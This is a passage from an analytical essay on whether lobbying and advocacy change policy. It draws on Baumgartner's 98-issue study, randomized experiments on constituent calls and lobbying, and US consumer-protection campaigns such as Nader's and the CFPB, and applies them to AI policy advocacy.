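The administration's position mattered far more than resources in the team's models. The administration actively sought change on 12 of the 98 issues, and policy changed significantly on seven of them within two years. It actively defended existing policy on 18 issues, and policy changed significantly on only one of them in that time.

Powerful allies can make up for a group's lack of money. ACT UP, an AIDS activist group with no lobbyists and no paid staff, and other groups wanted cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa. The drug companies' trade association opposed them. Congress dropped a provision for the drugs from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. In a dispute about who may join a credit union, banks faced the credit unions, a smaller industry with a friendly image and, more importantly, its own sympathetic federal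 regulator. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes the banks' long record of losing such fights.

Citizen groups in the sample had an average of 3.2 rank-and-file legislators and officials on their side, compared with 2.4 for businesses. But they had fewer than half as many allies among party leaders and in the White House as businesses did. An AI advocate who gets many legislators to sign a letter may therefore have the less useful sort of support.

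The 78% is not a reliable estimate of the effect of recruiting an ally. Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials have little time and prefer to lead on issues where they can predict success. A senator who joins a campaign that is about to win makes allies look more valuable without changing the result. The 78% also rests on only 23 issues, so chance could easily have moved it by ten points.

Mahoney and Baumgartner find that officials respond to the combined strength of a side, including its lobbying resources, rather than to any single group's resources. Money might therefore help a group by attracting allies. A model that holds the number of allies constant, as the model for defenders does, would not capture that part of money's effect.

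Even advocates with broad support and no organized opposition can fail for lack of time. Nearly 100 organizations supported the bill to abolish the telephone tax, no one organized against it, and it passed the House with only two dissenting votes. The Senate had other priorities and never got to it. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the repeal affordable was gone.

### Why early wins may not last

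The administration's estimated effect also fell by about half between the second year and the fourth, partly because presidents change. In 1997 the Interior Department under Clinton restricted the land that mines could use for processing ore, and environmentalists celebrated. George W. Bush's appointees rescinded the policy after he took office in 2001. Bush also revoked Clinton's workplace ergonomics rule.

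Baumgartner has an argument for why victories in the short run might have little to do with power at all. He assumes that policy at any time reflects the power of the groups involved, plus chance:

policy = power + chance

It follows that

change in policy = change in power + change in chance

Over a few years the balance of power hardly changes, so the first term on the right is close to zero and policy shifts more or less at random. Because the rich won the important fights years ago, they can benefit greatly from existing policy and still win only half of the fights about changing it.

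If each round's luck is independent of the last, the equation also implies that a group that wins because it was unusually lucky should expect to lose some ground later, when its luck is more ordinary. A victory that came from a real gain in power should be more durable.

Some rules in the sample lasted. Congress unanimously passed a law to reduce needle injuries in hospitals, and nobody tried to repeal it. In its last year, the Clinton administration cut the sulfur allowed in gasoline by 90%. That rule was very expensive for oil refiners, but car manufacturers had sided with environmentalists and the scientific evidence was strong. The Bush administration kept the rule and extended it to diesel. These are only two cases, but they suggest that support from part of an industry can protect a rule after a sympathetic president leaves office.

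The theory fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, but there has been little AI-specific federal law for anyone to shape. It also assumes a stable balance of power, but companies and safety groups have both acquired large new political funds since 2025.

Four years is also short for a study of policy. Of the 98 issues, 30 (31%) changed during the first two-year Congress, and ten of the remaining 68 (15%) changed during the second. After ten years, about 62 issues would have changed if the rate had stayed at 15% per Congress, or about 47 if it had kept halving, and nobody knows which is closer. Baumgartner told Derewicz that the team might have seen a lot more change had it continued for ten or twenty years. But *Informational Lobbying* (Lerner 2020), a review of research on lobbying Congress, cites Kang's finding that policies which fail in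 one Congress have a poor chance in later ones.

One of Derewicz's own claims shows the danger of judging an outcome too early. He wrote that the oil industry had always lost its battle to drill in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, despite outspending environmental groups by $169 million to $22 million in 2009. In December 2017, Congress voted to open the refuge to drilling.

### Other samples, other answers

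Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a gloomier conclusion from a different set of issues. They took 1,779 questions about proposed policy changes from US opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each change happened. Their best-known result, as reported in Vote Earth Now's article *Study*, is that the government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent Americans supported and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

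Gilens and Page also recorded the positions of prominent interest groups. They estimated that business groups had almost twice as much effect as mass-membership groups such as trade unions and AARP, which represents older Americans. Both effects were clearly positive. Few AI advocates resemble AARP, however, so the result is of little help in predicting the influence of an organization with 15 staff and no members.

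Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* suggests a way to reconcile these results with those from the 98 issues Baumgartner's team studied. Washington is crowded with lobbyists, and only the hundred or so largest lobbying organizations can afford to work on many issues at once. Gilens and Page studied that top tier and found that it usually got its way, while Baumgartner's team averaged over organizations of all sizes, which hid the top tier's advantage.

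This explanation is plausible, but Baumgartner's team counted how many organizations from *Fortune* magazine's list of Washington's 25 most powerful lobbies were on each side, and found no relationship between that number and success. On 17 issues, members of the list opposed each other. A simpler explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. Gilens and Page looked at whether a policy passed when powerful groups favored it on balance, while Baumgartner's team compared rival sides on issues that were often too obscure for any pollster to ask about. Neither design establishes whether the groups changed what would otherwise have happened.

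Historians give interest groups more credit. In the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), the political scientist Matt Grossmann describes a compilation of 790 significant US policy changes since 1945, based on historians' accounts. These accounts often cite interest groups as a cause. The period is long enough to include slow campaigns, but the compilation covers only changes that happened, so it omits failed campaigns. Historians may also give too much weight to organizations that kept good archives.

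The wider literature is equally unsettled. Lerner summarizes a 2002 review by Paul Burstein and April Linton, who collected 230 estimates of the effect of political organizations on policy from 53 articles. About half were statistically significant, and Burstein and Linton judged only about a fifth to be important in practice. They also found that studies detected effects more often when they measured what groups did with their resources, not just the resources themselves. Lerner thinks lobbying works best on issues with little public visibility, as Culpepper's theory would suggest. In the 98 issues, public attention by itself had almost no correlation with whether policy changed, but this correlation does not measure which side gained when policy did change.

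### When business loses in Europe

Business seems to do worse in EU lawmaking than its reputation suggests. In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall examined 70 legislative proposals and found that business was on average less successful than citizen groups. Like the citizen groups, the European Commission and Parliament often wanted more regulation, which left business defending existing rules against the institutions writing new ones. Business did better when an issue attracted little conflict.

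Much of this result's apparent conflict with the American finding that defenders usually win comes from how the researchers chose their cases. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall chose proposals that the Commission had already put forward, most of which become law in some form. Baumgartner's team included ideas that no official had taken up. If European companies had persuaded the Commission to drop a proposal before publication, it would not have been among the 70, and the study would not have counted it as a business victory. The European result is therefore most useful for forecasting what happens to an AI bill once the Commission has committed itself to it.

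The US and European findings do agree that governments are participants with aims of their own. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010), in *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates*, re-examined the 191 sides in the 98 Washington issues that had at least two members. Only 14% of these sides consisted entirely of outside organizations. About 40% had a fairly even balance of organizations and officials, and officials dominated another 23%.

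### Do broad coalitions help?

Advocates often recruit unlikely partners, hoping a mixed coalition will look more legitimate. The number of participants on a side made almost no difference in the 98 issues, but who they were may have mattered. Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed labor unions, but only nine of 16 other issues on which it faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they are encouraging for advocates who can ally with a professional association, such as one for doctors.

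Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) examines lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions had an advantage on issues that attracted a lot of attention but not on quieter ones. This makes sense if politicians read a diverse coalition as a sign of broad public support, which matters most to them when the public is watching. In research on joint comments to US agencies, Maraam Dwidar found that coalitions with more diverse members had more influence, so diversity may also help in some low-profile settings.

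Broad coalitions have drawbacks that these studies don't capture well. Partners have to agree on what to ask for, and a demand that only one of them cares about is usually the easiest to drop. A privacy group and a software company might jointly win a transparency law after giving up on fines. The coalition would count as successful in most datasets, even though the privacy group had lost most of what it originally wanted.

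### Comments on agency rules

Almost all of the 98 issues involved Congress, which may make lobbying look more evenly matched than it is. A Cato Institute review of the book points out that agencies may not attract the same broad, competing sides. Most legislators hear from both sides on a major bill, but a technical rule might interest only the companies that must follow it.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments with the final text of more than 30 federal rules issued between 1994 and 2001. Final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters had asked for, and more so when business made up a larger share of the commenters. Other commenters had no detectable influence. Culpepper's theory predicts this pattern for technical rule-making.

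Part of the explanation may be that companies know more about their own operations and can offer usable wording. An agency also has to expect a lawsuit if it ignores a serious objection, and companies can afford to sue. But comments are only the visible part of the process, and a comparison of drafts with final rules leaves out anything advocates achieved before the draft was published. If they had already persuaded the agency by then, they would have had little left to ask for and would appear to have had no influence.

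*Policy Influence*, a chapter by Devin Judge-Lord on public pressure campaigns, cites Steven Balla and colleagues (2020), who found that form letters had less influence than sophisticated comments. Judge-Lord adds that earlier scholars had not tested whether having more people behind a coalition improves its chances of success. An advocacy group might use a mass campaign to get a legislator's attention while sending the agency a detailed legal submission. The form letters could then help even if nobody at the agency learned anything from them.

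### What AI policy experts say about industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry influences US policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others.

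These are opinions from a small group, and Wei and colleagues did not test them against policy outcomes. Still, agenda-setting is the kind of influence that Baumgartner's team was least able to measure, because they sampled issues that a lobbyist was already working on. If AI companies persuade officials that a problem is not worth discussing and advocates give up on it, a sample like theirs would miss the companies' success.

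## Experiments on lobbying and surveys of what insiders believe

A legislator who hears from advocates and then votes their way may have planned to anyway, especially since campaigns often contact people who are already nearly persuaded. Several political scientists have avoided this problem by working with real campaigns and randomly choosing which legislators to contact. If the contacted legislators vote differently from the rest by more than chance would explain, the contact probably caused the difference.

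### Emails and calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan, who studies political campaigns at Michigan State University, ran one of these experiments with a New Hampshire coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020), a guide for campaigners, reports that Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators (out of more than 400) into treatment and control groups. Constituents then emailed only the treatment group. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that legislators received about three emails each and that the campaign raised support by 20 percentage points.

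That is a surprisingly large effect for three emails, though each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The true effect could be much smaller, because with two groups of 60, the margin of error would be roughly 18 points either way before any statistical adjustment.

In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar test on all 148 Michigan legislators. A coalition wanted a law requiring every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and connected anyone willing to urge a yes vote to their legislator's office. Legislators in the treatment groups were due to get 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. In *Call Your Legislator* (2014), Bergan and Cole estimate that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill on final passage.

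Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents about obscure bills, so even a handful of calls gets their attention. He expects smaller effects on highly publicized and polarizing issues. The Michigan calls also had little other campaigning to compete with, though some coalition members lobbied directly and at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill.

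Companies can use this method too. A consulting firm found the Michigan callers, and an AI company worried about a bill could hire the same firm. The experiment is good evidence that constituents can influence legislators, but it doesn't show that advocates have an advantage over companies in mobilizing constituents.

Messages that take little effort to send may also lose their influence. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the volume of messages had no effect on responsiveness for high-salience issues and a negative effect for low-salience ones. Legislators may take the first few messages as a sign that somebody cares, but see a thousand more as the product of software. Chatbots probably make this worse, because they make it easy to write a thousand letters that all look personal.

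### Expertise from lobbyists

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) found no effect in four experiments with three lobbyists. The experiments tested a claim professional lobbyists often make, that their value lies in what they know.

In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed members of a southern state's lower house in person about bills chosen at random from a list of 16. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. The researchers then counted who formally signed on to each bill as a cosponsor. The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association for colleges sent legislators information about education funding. In these, the researchers counted supportive tweets.

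| Experiment | Legislators | Contact | Outcome | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire smoking bill | 120 | About three emails from constituents | Key votes | +20 |
| Michigan anti-bullying bill | 148 | Calls from constituents | Final vote | +12 |
| Southern state, 2016 | 81 | Briefing by a citizen advocate | Cosponsorship | −1.2 |
| Northern state, 2016 | 210 | Research sheet by email | Tweets | −1.4 |
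| Northern state, 2017 | 206 | Research sheet by email and post | Tweets | −0.9 |
| Northern state, 2018 | 196 | Email from a trade association president | Tweets | 0.0 |

None of the last four estimates differs significantly from zero. The first three of these four are precise enough to rule out a rise of three points or more. In the 2018 experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted about the program.

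The northern experiments are a weak test of lobbying as a whole. In two of them, the lobbyist also emailed the control group to ask for a supportive tweet, so those experiments measured only the added effect of a one-page research sheet. All four experiments took place late in the process, when the bills were largely written. The researchers also excluded party leaders, who were among the most important legislators, because the college's lobbyist wouldn't leave contact with them to chance. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on how to recruit the high-level allies who mattered most in Baumgartner's 98 issues.

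Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust the same information more when it comes from a nonpartisan legislative staffer. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills that a staffer briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But the staffer happened to draw two unusually popular bills. Adjusting for this lowers the estimated effect to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found an effect of about 5 points, so the conclusion may still be right.

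Two other trials that they summarize support the same conclusion. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but did not work when they talked in the capitol building.

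Campaign donations help people get meetings with congressional officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of the members had given to campaigns, but each request was randomly assigned to describe them either as donors or only as constituents. According to Magee, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. This puts advocacy groups with small budgets at a disadvantage in getting meetings, although the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

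### Protests and appeals to supporters

Advocates who can't get a meeting may hold a demonstration. The sociologist Charles Tilly proposed that protesters impress those in power by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested this on 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 government ministers. Each watched two made-up television reports about a march for a fairer asylum procedure. The reports differed in whether the march stayed peaceful, whether the marchers agreed on their demand, whether about 500 or more than 5,000 people came, and whether they planned to march again.

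The politicians then rated on a scale from 0 to 10 how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers and whether they intended to act. Larger marches and united marches each raised these ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. Peaceful behavior raised agreement by 0.4 points but had no clear effect on the other two ratings. The marchers' commitment had no statistically significant effect on any of the ratings.

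A march that did well on all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for one that did badly on all four. Politicians' existing views mattered far more. The model's predicted agreement ranged from 2.4 for the least sympathetic kind of politician to 8.6 for the most sympathetic. Wouters and Walgrave found no evidence that protest features affected sympathetic and unsympathetic politicians differently.

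Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, found that peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions from 1,003 local politicians. Protest size played a more limited role, mostly in getting an issue onto a party's agenda. Every news clip in the experiment showed a protest, so the results can compare one kind of protest with another but can't show whether protesting is better than staying home. The politicians also gave their ratings a minute after a clip, which is weak evidence of how they would vote.

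In the mixed version of the Belgian march, some people were demonstrating for peace in Syria. No Belgian party opposed this, but politicians still took the march less seriously. A joint AI campaign in which one group talks about biased hiring software and another about human extinction might also suffer from a lack of unity, even if legislators sympathize with both.

Campaigns also need supporters to act, and the most persuasive message may not be the best way to get them to do so. Magee describes an experiment in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed more than 100,000 people about climate change. Warnings that climate change threatened people's health or food moved opinion in the campaign's direction but reduced petition signatures by 13% and 15%. Levine and Kline think the warnings made readers feel they had less to spare. AI safety groups that warn of catastrophe could face the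 same trade-off, although the experiment did not test an AI message.

An advocacy group can succeed in mobilizing its supporters and still not get the policy it wants. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues studied a 2019 email campaign in which the main British anti-Brexit organization assigned 119,362 supporters to different groups. Their main finding was that mass emails affected how supporters lobbied their legislators. Britain left the European Union a few months later without the second referendum the organization wanted.

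### From one vote to ten years

The effect on a bill's chance of passing can differ from the 12-point effect on each legislator. The Michigan House has 110 members, so contacting all of them would add about 13 votes. Those votes would change the outcome only if the bill would otherwise have fallen short by 13 or fewer. On an obscure bill that most members already like, the calls may change many votes without affecting whether it passes.

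To have a lasting effect, a law also has to be enforced and survive later challenges. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 50% to 60%. If authorities enforce half of such laws, and 60% of the enforced laws survive later challenges, the chance of a lasting rule rises from 15% to 18%, so the campaign's lasting influence is three percentage points. It would be smaller if the bill would probably have passed the next year anyway.

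Opponents also respond to lobbying. The researchers in Michigan and New Hampshire varied one side's messages, and no rival campaign changed its own in response. Over ten years, a trade association that loses because constituents called their legislators can organize calls too.

There is little experimental evidence on whether lobbying has delayed effects. Camp and colleagues lobbied mostly the same northern legislators on the same two budget items in 2016 and 2017. Support in the second year was 2.4% among legislators they had never sent the research sheet, 3.2% among those who had received it in only one year, and 1.2% among those who had received it in both. However, a few emails a year apart are very different from a lobbyist's decade-long relationship with a committee chair, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of such relationships.

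The closest thing to a long randomized campaign comes from public health. Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues randomized 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, and organizers in some of them spent two and a half years campaigning against the sale of alcohol to young people. They held 1,518 one-on-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents. Magee, who runs an advocacy organization, reports that police, alcohol sellers and event sponsors changed their practices and that bars and shops became less likely to serve young people. A later five-community trial in the Cherokee Nation found an 18-point fall in successful purchases by young-looking buyers. These trials show that patient organizing can change local practice, where the people involved can check each other's behavior, but a state AI law would depend on distant companies and a later legislature.

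Despite these gaps, people already use the Bergan experiments to plan AI campaigns. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing one outcome through constituent messages would cost about $3.1 million for a California bill and $58 million for a federal version of SB 53, California's safety law for advanced AI models. The author scaled up from the two state experiments by population and doubled the result because Congress gets more messages. The author also cautions that nobody can simply buy a law this way, and that two experiments on one bill each are "not much to go on".

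Those figures are probably too low for a contested AI bill. The experiments involved issues that few people were fighting over, whereas AI companies now have enough money to answer a messaging campaign with a larger one. Still, a small number of real constituents can probably matter on a state bill that gets little attention.

### What politicians think their voters want

Constituents' calls could work by telling legislators something they didn't know. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) uses 3,765 surveys of state legislators and candidates from 2012 and 2014 to compare their guesses about local opinion with estimates from a large public survey. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by more than 20 percentage points on some gun control questions. Republicans accounted for much of the error,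 but wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats erred in the same direction.

The politicians' guesses were higher in districts where support was higher, but the guesses were biased overall. Broockman and Skovron suspect that the bias comes from which constituents contact politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House. In earlier decades there was no such gap, and politicians did not seem to make the same error. Broockman and Skovron accept that the bias could shrink or reverse if different people started contacting politicians.

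In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar errors among senior congressional staff. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted views of what constituents wanted. Those groups may cause the distortion, but staff who already share business's views may also prefer to talk to its lobbyists. If the groups cause some of it, it is likely to happen in AI policy too, because so much of the lobbying there is corporate.

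Some of these errors can be corrected. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. For an advocate with a popular proposal, a district poll could be a better use of resources than another expert briefing. In a district that opposed the proposal, the same poll would help industry.

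### What people around the industry believe

Unelected insiders also misjudge the public, as politicians do. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira surveyed unelected elites, whom Lewis (2024) describes in *From on High* as including lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. Society Today's *Egocentrism in Politics* quotes a longer definition that also covers think tank staff and businesspeople whose jobs involve dealing with government. This group is close to that of industry observers, though the survey was not about AI.

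Furnas and LaPira found that these insiders tend to assume the public agrees with them. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, put the error at about ten percentage points for people with strong views. If 60% of the public supported an AI rule, an insider who strongly opposed it would guess about 50%, and one who strongly supported it would guess about 70%. Advocates are therefore likely to overestimate public support for the rules they want. Pereira, in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, found that Swedish members of parliament also project their own views onto voters, and that they are exposed to some groups of voters more than others.

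Which way industry observers lean depends partly on what they want. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra published a survey in 2019 of more than 600 technology entrepreneurs, who were liberal on redistribution and social issues but conservative on regulation. If people in the technology industry project such views onto the public, as Furnas and LaPira's findings suggest, they would underestimate public support for AI rules, and might then underestimate the advocates who campaign for them.

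That mechanism is an inference, because none of these surveys asked people in or around the AI industry how likely advocates were to win, and the survey of entrepreneurs is older than ChatGPT. Many people in the AI industry also want more regulation, and they should make the opposite error. People who read the frequent polling on AI in 2026 should be less likely to stay badly mistaken, but the information may not change much else. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, an interview with Furnas and another researcher, reports that correcting elites' misperceptions did not change their own opinions.

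An observer can also misjudge the public and still forecast a campaign correctly. Someone who thinks 50% of voters support a rule when 60% do may still correctly predict that the bill will die in committee, as most bills do. The mistake might even improve the forecast if legislators also underestimate support, because the observer would then have a good idea of how they plan to vote. That forecast would fail if an advocate showed those legislators a poll of their own districts or got 22 constituents to call.

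## Consumer protection campaigns from car safety to financial products

The experiments on lobbying followed legislators for weeks or months, but US consumer campaigns go back to the 1960s, long enough to see which victories lasted. The 1966 car safety law and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau are two of the best-known wins, and advocates suffered two equally well-known defeats between 1978 and 1980. We can't estimate a base rate from four cases that people remember for their outcomes, but the cases give some idea of how such campaigns win and what undoes them later.

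### Ralph Nader and General Motors

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, arguing that carmakers knew how to make crashes more survivable and mostly chose not to. Until then, safety policy had focused on drivers. Nader's first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a compact General Motors (GM) car whose rear suspension, he argued, could make drivers lose control. He had an ally in Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose subcommittee had begun hearings on car safety before the book came out.

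GM hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his politics and sex life and followed him around Washington. GM said it wanted to know whether he was working with the lawyers behind more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair. After reporters exposed the investigation, GM's president, James Roche, apologized at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Nader sued for invasion of privacy, and GM paid him $425,000 in 1970, which he used to finance more consumer advocacy.

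GM only partly underestimated Nader, since it took him seriously enough to pay detectives to follow him. It seems to have misjudged what kind of opponent he was. It looked for a commercial motive, much as OpenAI did when it treated a house on a street formerly called Tesla Street as a sign of Elon Musk's funding. GM also seems to have given little thought to what would happen if Congress found out about the detectives.

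Some car safety law would probably have passed anyway. President Johnson had sent Congress a bill before Roche's apology, but it allowed but did not require the government to set safety standards. The companies wanted to keep standards voluntary. The final law made federal standards mandatory, and it passed the Senate 76–0 and the House 371–0. Nader's side lost on criminal penalties for companies that knowingly broke the rules. He therefore probably had more influence on how strong the law was than on whether one passed. Nader was a nearly pure example of Wilson's policy entrepreneur, although GM's own actions caused the scandal.

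### Did the law save lives?

The US road death rate fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads, better emergency care and campaigns against drunk driving account for some of the fall, and the rate had already dropped a great deal in the decades before the 1966 federal car safety law.

Charles Kahane, a statistician at the federal car safety agency, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Federal standards don't account for all of those lives, because manufacturers introduced some of the technologies before any standard required them, and later state laws did much to get people to wear seat belts.

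The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Robert Crandall and John Graham re-examined this in 1984 and found some evidence of riskier driving but a large net reduction in deaths, a conclusion that has held up better than Peltzman's. Even if the law accounted for only a tenth of the lives saved in Kahane's estimate, it would have saved about 61,000 people.

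The standards also survived a serious attempt to weaken them. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule that would have required air bags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons for dropping the rule. Congress wrote air bags into law in 1991. Advocates had wanted the rule for years, but they had a great deal of help from insurers, who would save money if fewer people got hurt.

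Standards that annoy the public are more likely to be reversed. Most 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, which was one way for manufacturers to meet a federal standard. Drivers hated this, and later that year Congress barred federal regulators from requiring such a device.

### The defeats of the late 1970s

Nader and his allies next wanted a federal Consumer Protection Agency. Its lawyers would have argued for consumers before other agencies and in court, but it would have issued no rules. Their advocacy might have helped counter the bias toward business that Yackee and Yackee later found in rule-making.

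The House voted on versions of the bill four times.

| Year | For | Against | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 344 | 44 | Died in the Senate |
| 1974 | 293 | 94 | Died in the Senate |
| 1975 | 208 | 199 | Sponsors gave up after President Ford threatened a veto |
| 1978 | 189 | 227 | Defeated |

In 1977 the advocates had good reason to be confident. They had won many consumer and environmental laws, the new president, Jimmy Carter, supported the proposed consumer protection agency, and Democrats held about two-thirds of the House. But support for the bill had fallen at every vote. Some of the earlier yes votes may also have carried little political risk, because members expected the Senate or the president to stop the bill. Once it could become law, the same members had to defend their votes to businesses in their districts.

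Those businesses had organized since the 1960s. In 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer who soon joined the Supreme Court, wrote a memo to the US Chamber of Commerce complaining that few groups had as little influence in government as businessmen. He named Nader as perhaps their most effective opponent. If anything, Powell exaggerated advocates' power, so executives who read the memo were unlikely to underestimate it.

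The political scientist David Vogel describes what followed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989). The number of companies with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to almost 2,500 in 1982. Chief executives of large companies founded the Business Roundtable in 1972 and lobbied legislators in person. Trade associations got local shop owners and manufacturers to contact their representatives, roughly as the Michigan consulting firm later did with constituents for the anti-bullying bill. Vogel thinks the economy mattered too, because people are more willing to put burdens on business when they take prosperity for granted, and they no longer took it for granted after the 1974–75 recession and years of inflation.

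The fight over children's advertising went even worse for advocates. In 1977, Action for Children's Television and the Center for Science in the Public Interest petitioned the FTC to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had helped write many of the previous decade's consumer laws as a Senate aide. In 1978 his staff went further than the petitions and proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that ads are meant to sell them something.

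Broadcasters, advertisers, and cereal, candy and toy companies all opposed the FTC's plan to regulate children's advertising. The *Washington Post*, which did not generally oppose consumer laws, called the FTC a "national nanny" in an editorial, and the debate shifted from tooth decay to whether government should do parents' work for them. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse briefly and passed a law barring the agency from using unfairness as a basis for regulating children's advertising. The FTC abandoned the proposed rule in 1981.

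Business won this very public fight. Under Culpepper's theory, companies should do worse when voters are watching, but here the attention hurt the regulator, as it hurt supporters of the Swiss inheritance tax. The advocates had a powerful ally in government who agreed with them almost completely. That may have contributed to their defeat, because nobody inside the FTC seems to have made them consider what Congress would tolerate. Pertschuk later wrote a book about the period, *Revolt Against Regulation* (1982).

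Congress's restriction on the FTC is still law. By the four tests, this industry victory is one of the most successful outcomes in this history.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, published an article called "Unsafe at Any Rate". She pointed out that nobody could legally sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of bursting into flames, but a lender could sell a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of putting a family out of its home. Several agencies shared responsibility for consumer lending, but it was a minor duty for most of them. Warren proposed a single agency that would focus almost entirely on it.

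A year later the financial system nearly collapsed, partly because of such mortgages. President Obama adopted the idea in 2009, and more than 200 consumer, labor and civil rights groups formed Americans for Financial Reform to campaign for it. The Chamber of Commerce ran advertisements warning that the agency would regulate the local butcher. Congress created the Bureau in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act.

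Congress would probably have passed some financial reform after a crisis of that size. A separate consumer agency is harder to explain without Warren and the coalition. Banks fought it harder than most other parts of the bill, and an amendment to remove it failed in the House by only 15 votes. The case fits Sabatier's advice to have a proposal ready before the shock. Car dealers, however, got an exemption. Warren set up the Bureau while serving as a special adviser to Obama, but Senate Republicans opposed her as director, so he nominated Richard Cordray in 2011.

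Congress funded the Bureau through the Federal Reserve, so that it would not have to ask for a budget every year, and put it under a single director with a five-year term. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will, so a structure meant to protect the Bureau from politics left one presidential appointee in control of it. The Court upheld the funding in 2024. By its own count, the Bureau had won about $21 billion in relief for consumers by early 2025.

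### What is left of the Bureau

The second Trump administration told the Bureau's staff to stop most work in February 2025. It first planned to cut about 88% of the workforce, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026). The Bureau also withdrew 70 guidance documents and proposed rules. It dismissed 17 of the 34 enforcement cases that were open at the end of January 2025, and it cannot bring 16 of those again.

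The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that the Bureau had closed 83% of its open examinations of financial companies and ended 57% of its enforcement cases. The Bureau has started one case under its new priorities, whereas it historically started between 8 and 56 a year. It has also stopped taking part in joint examinations with the states. The Bureau said the changes were meant to reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority.

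Almost 40% of the staff (679 people) left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026, which implies that a little over 1,000 remained. A newer plan would cut the workforce by 67%. If that cut is measured from the January 2025 staff, as GAO's figures suggest, fewer than 600 people would be left.

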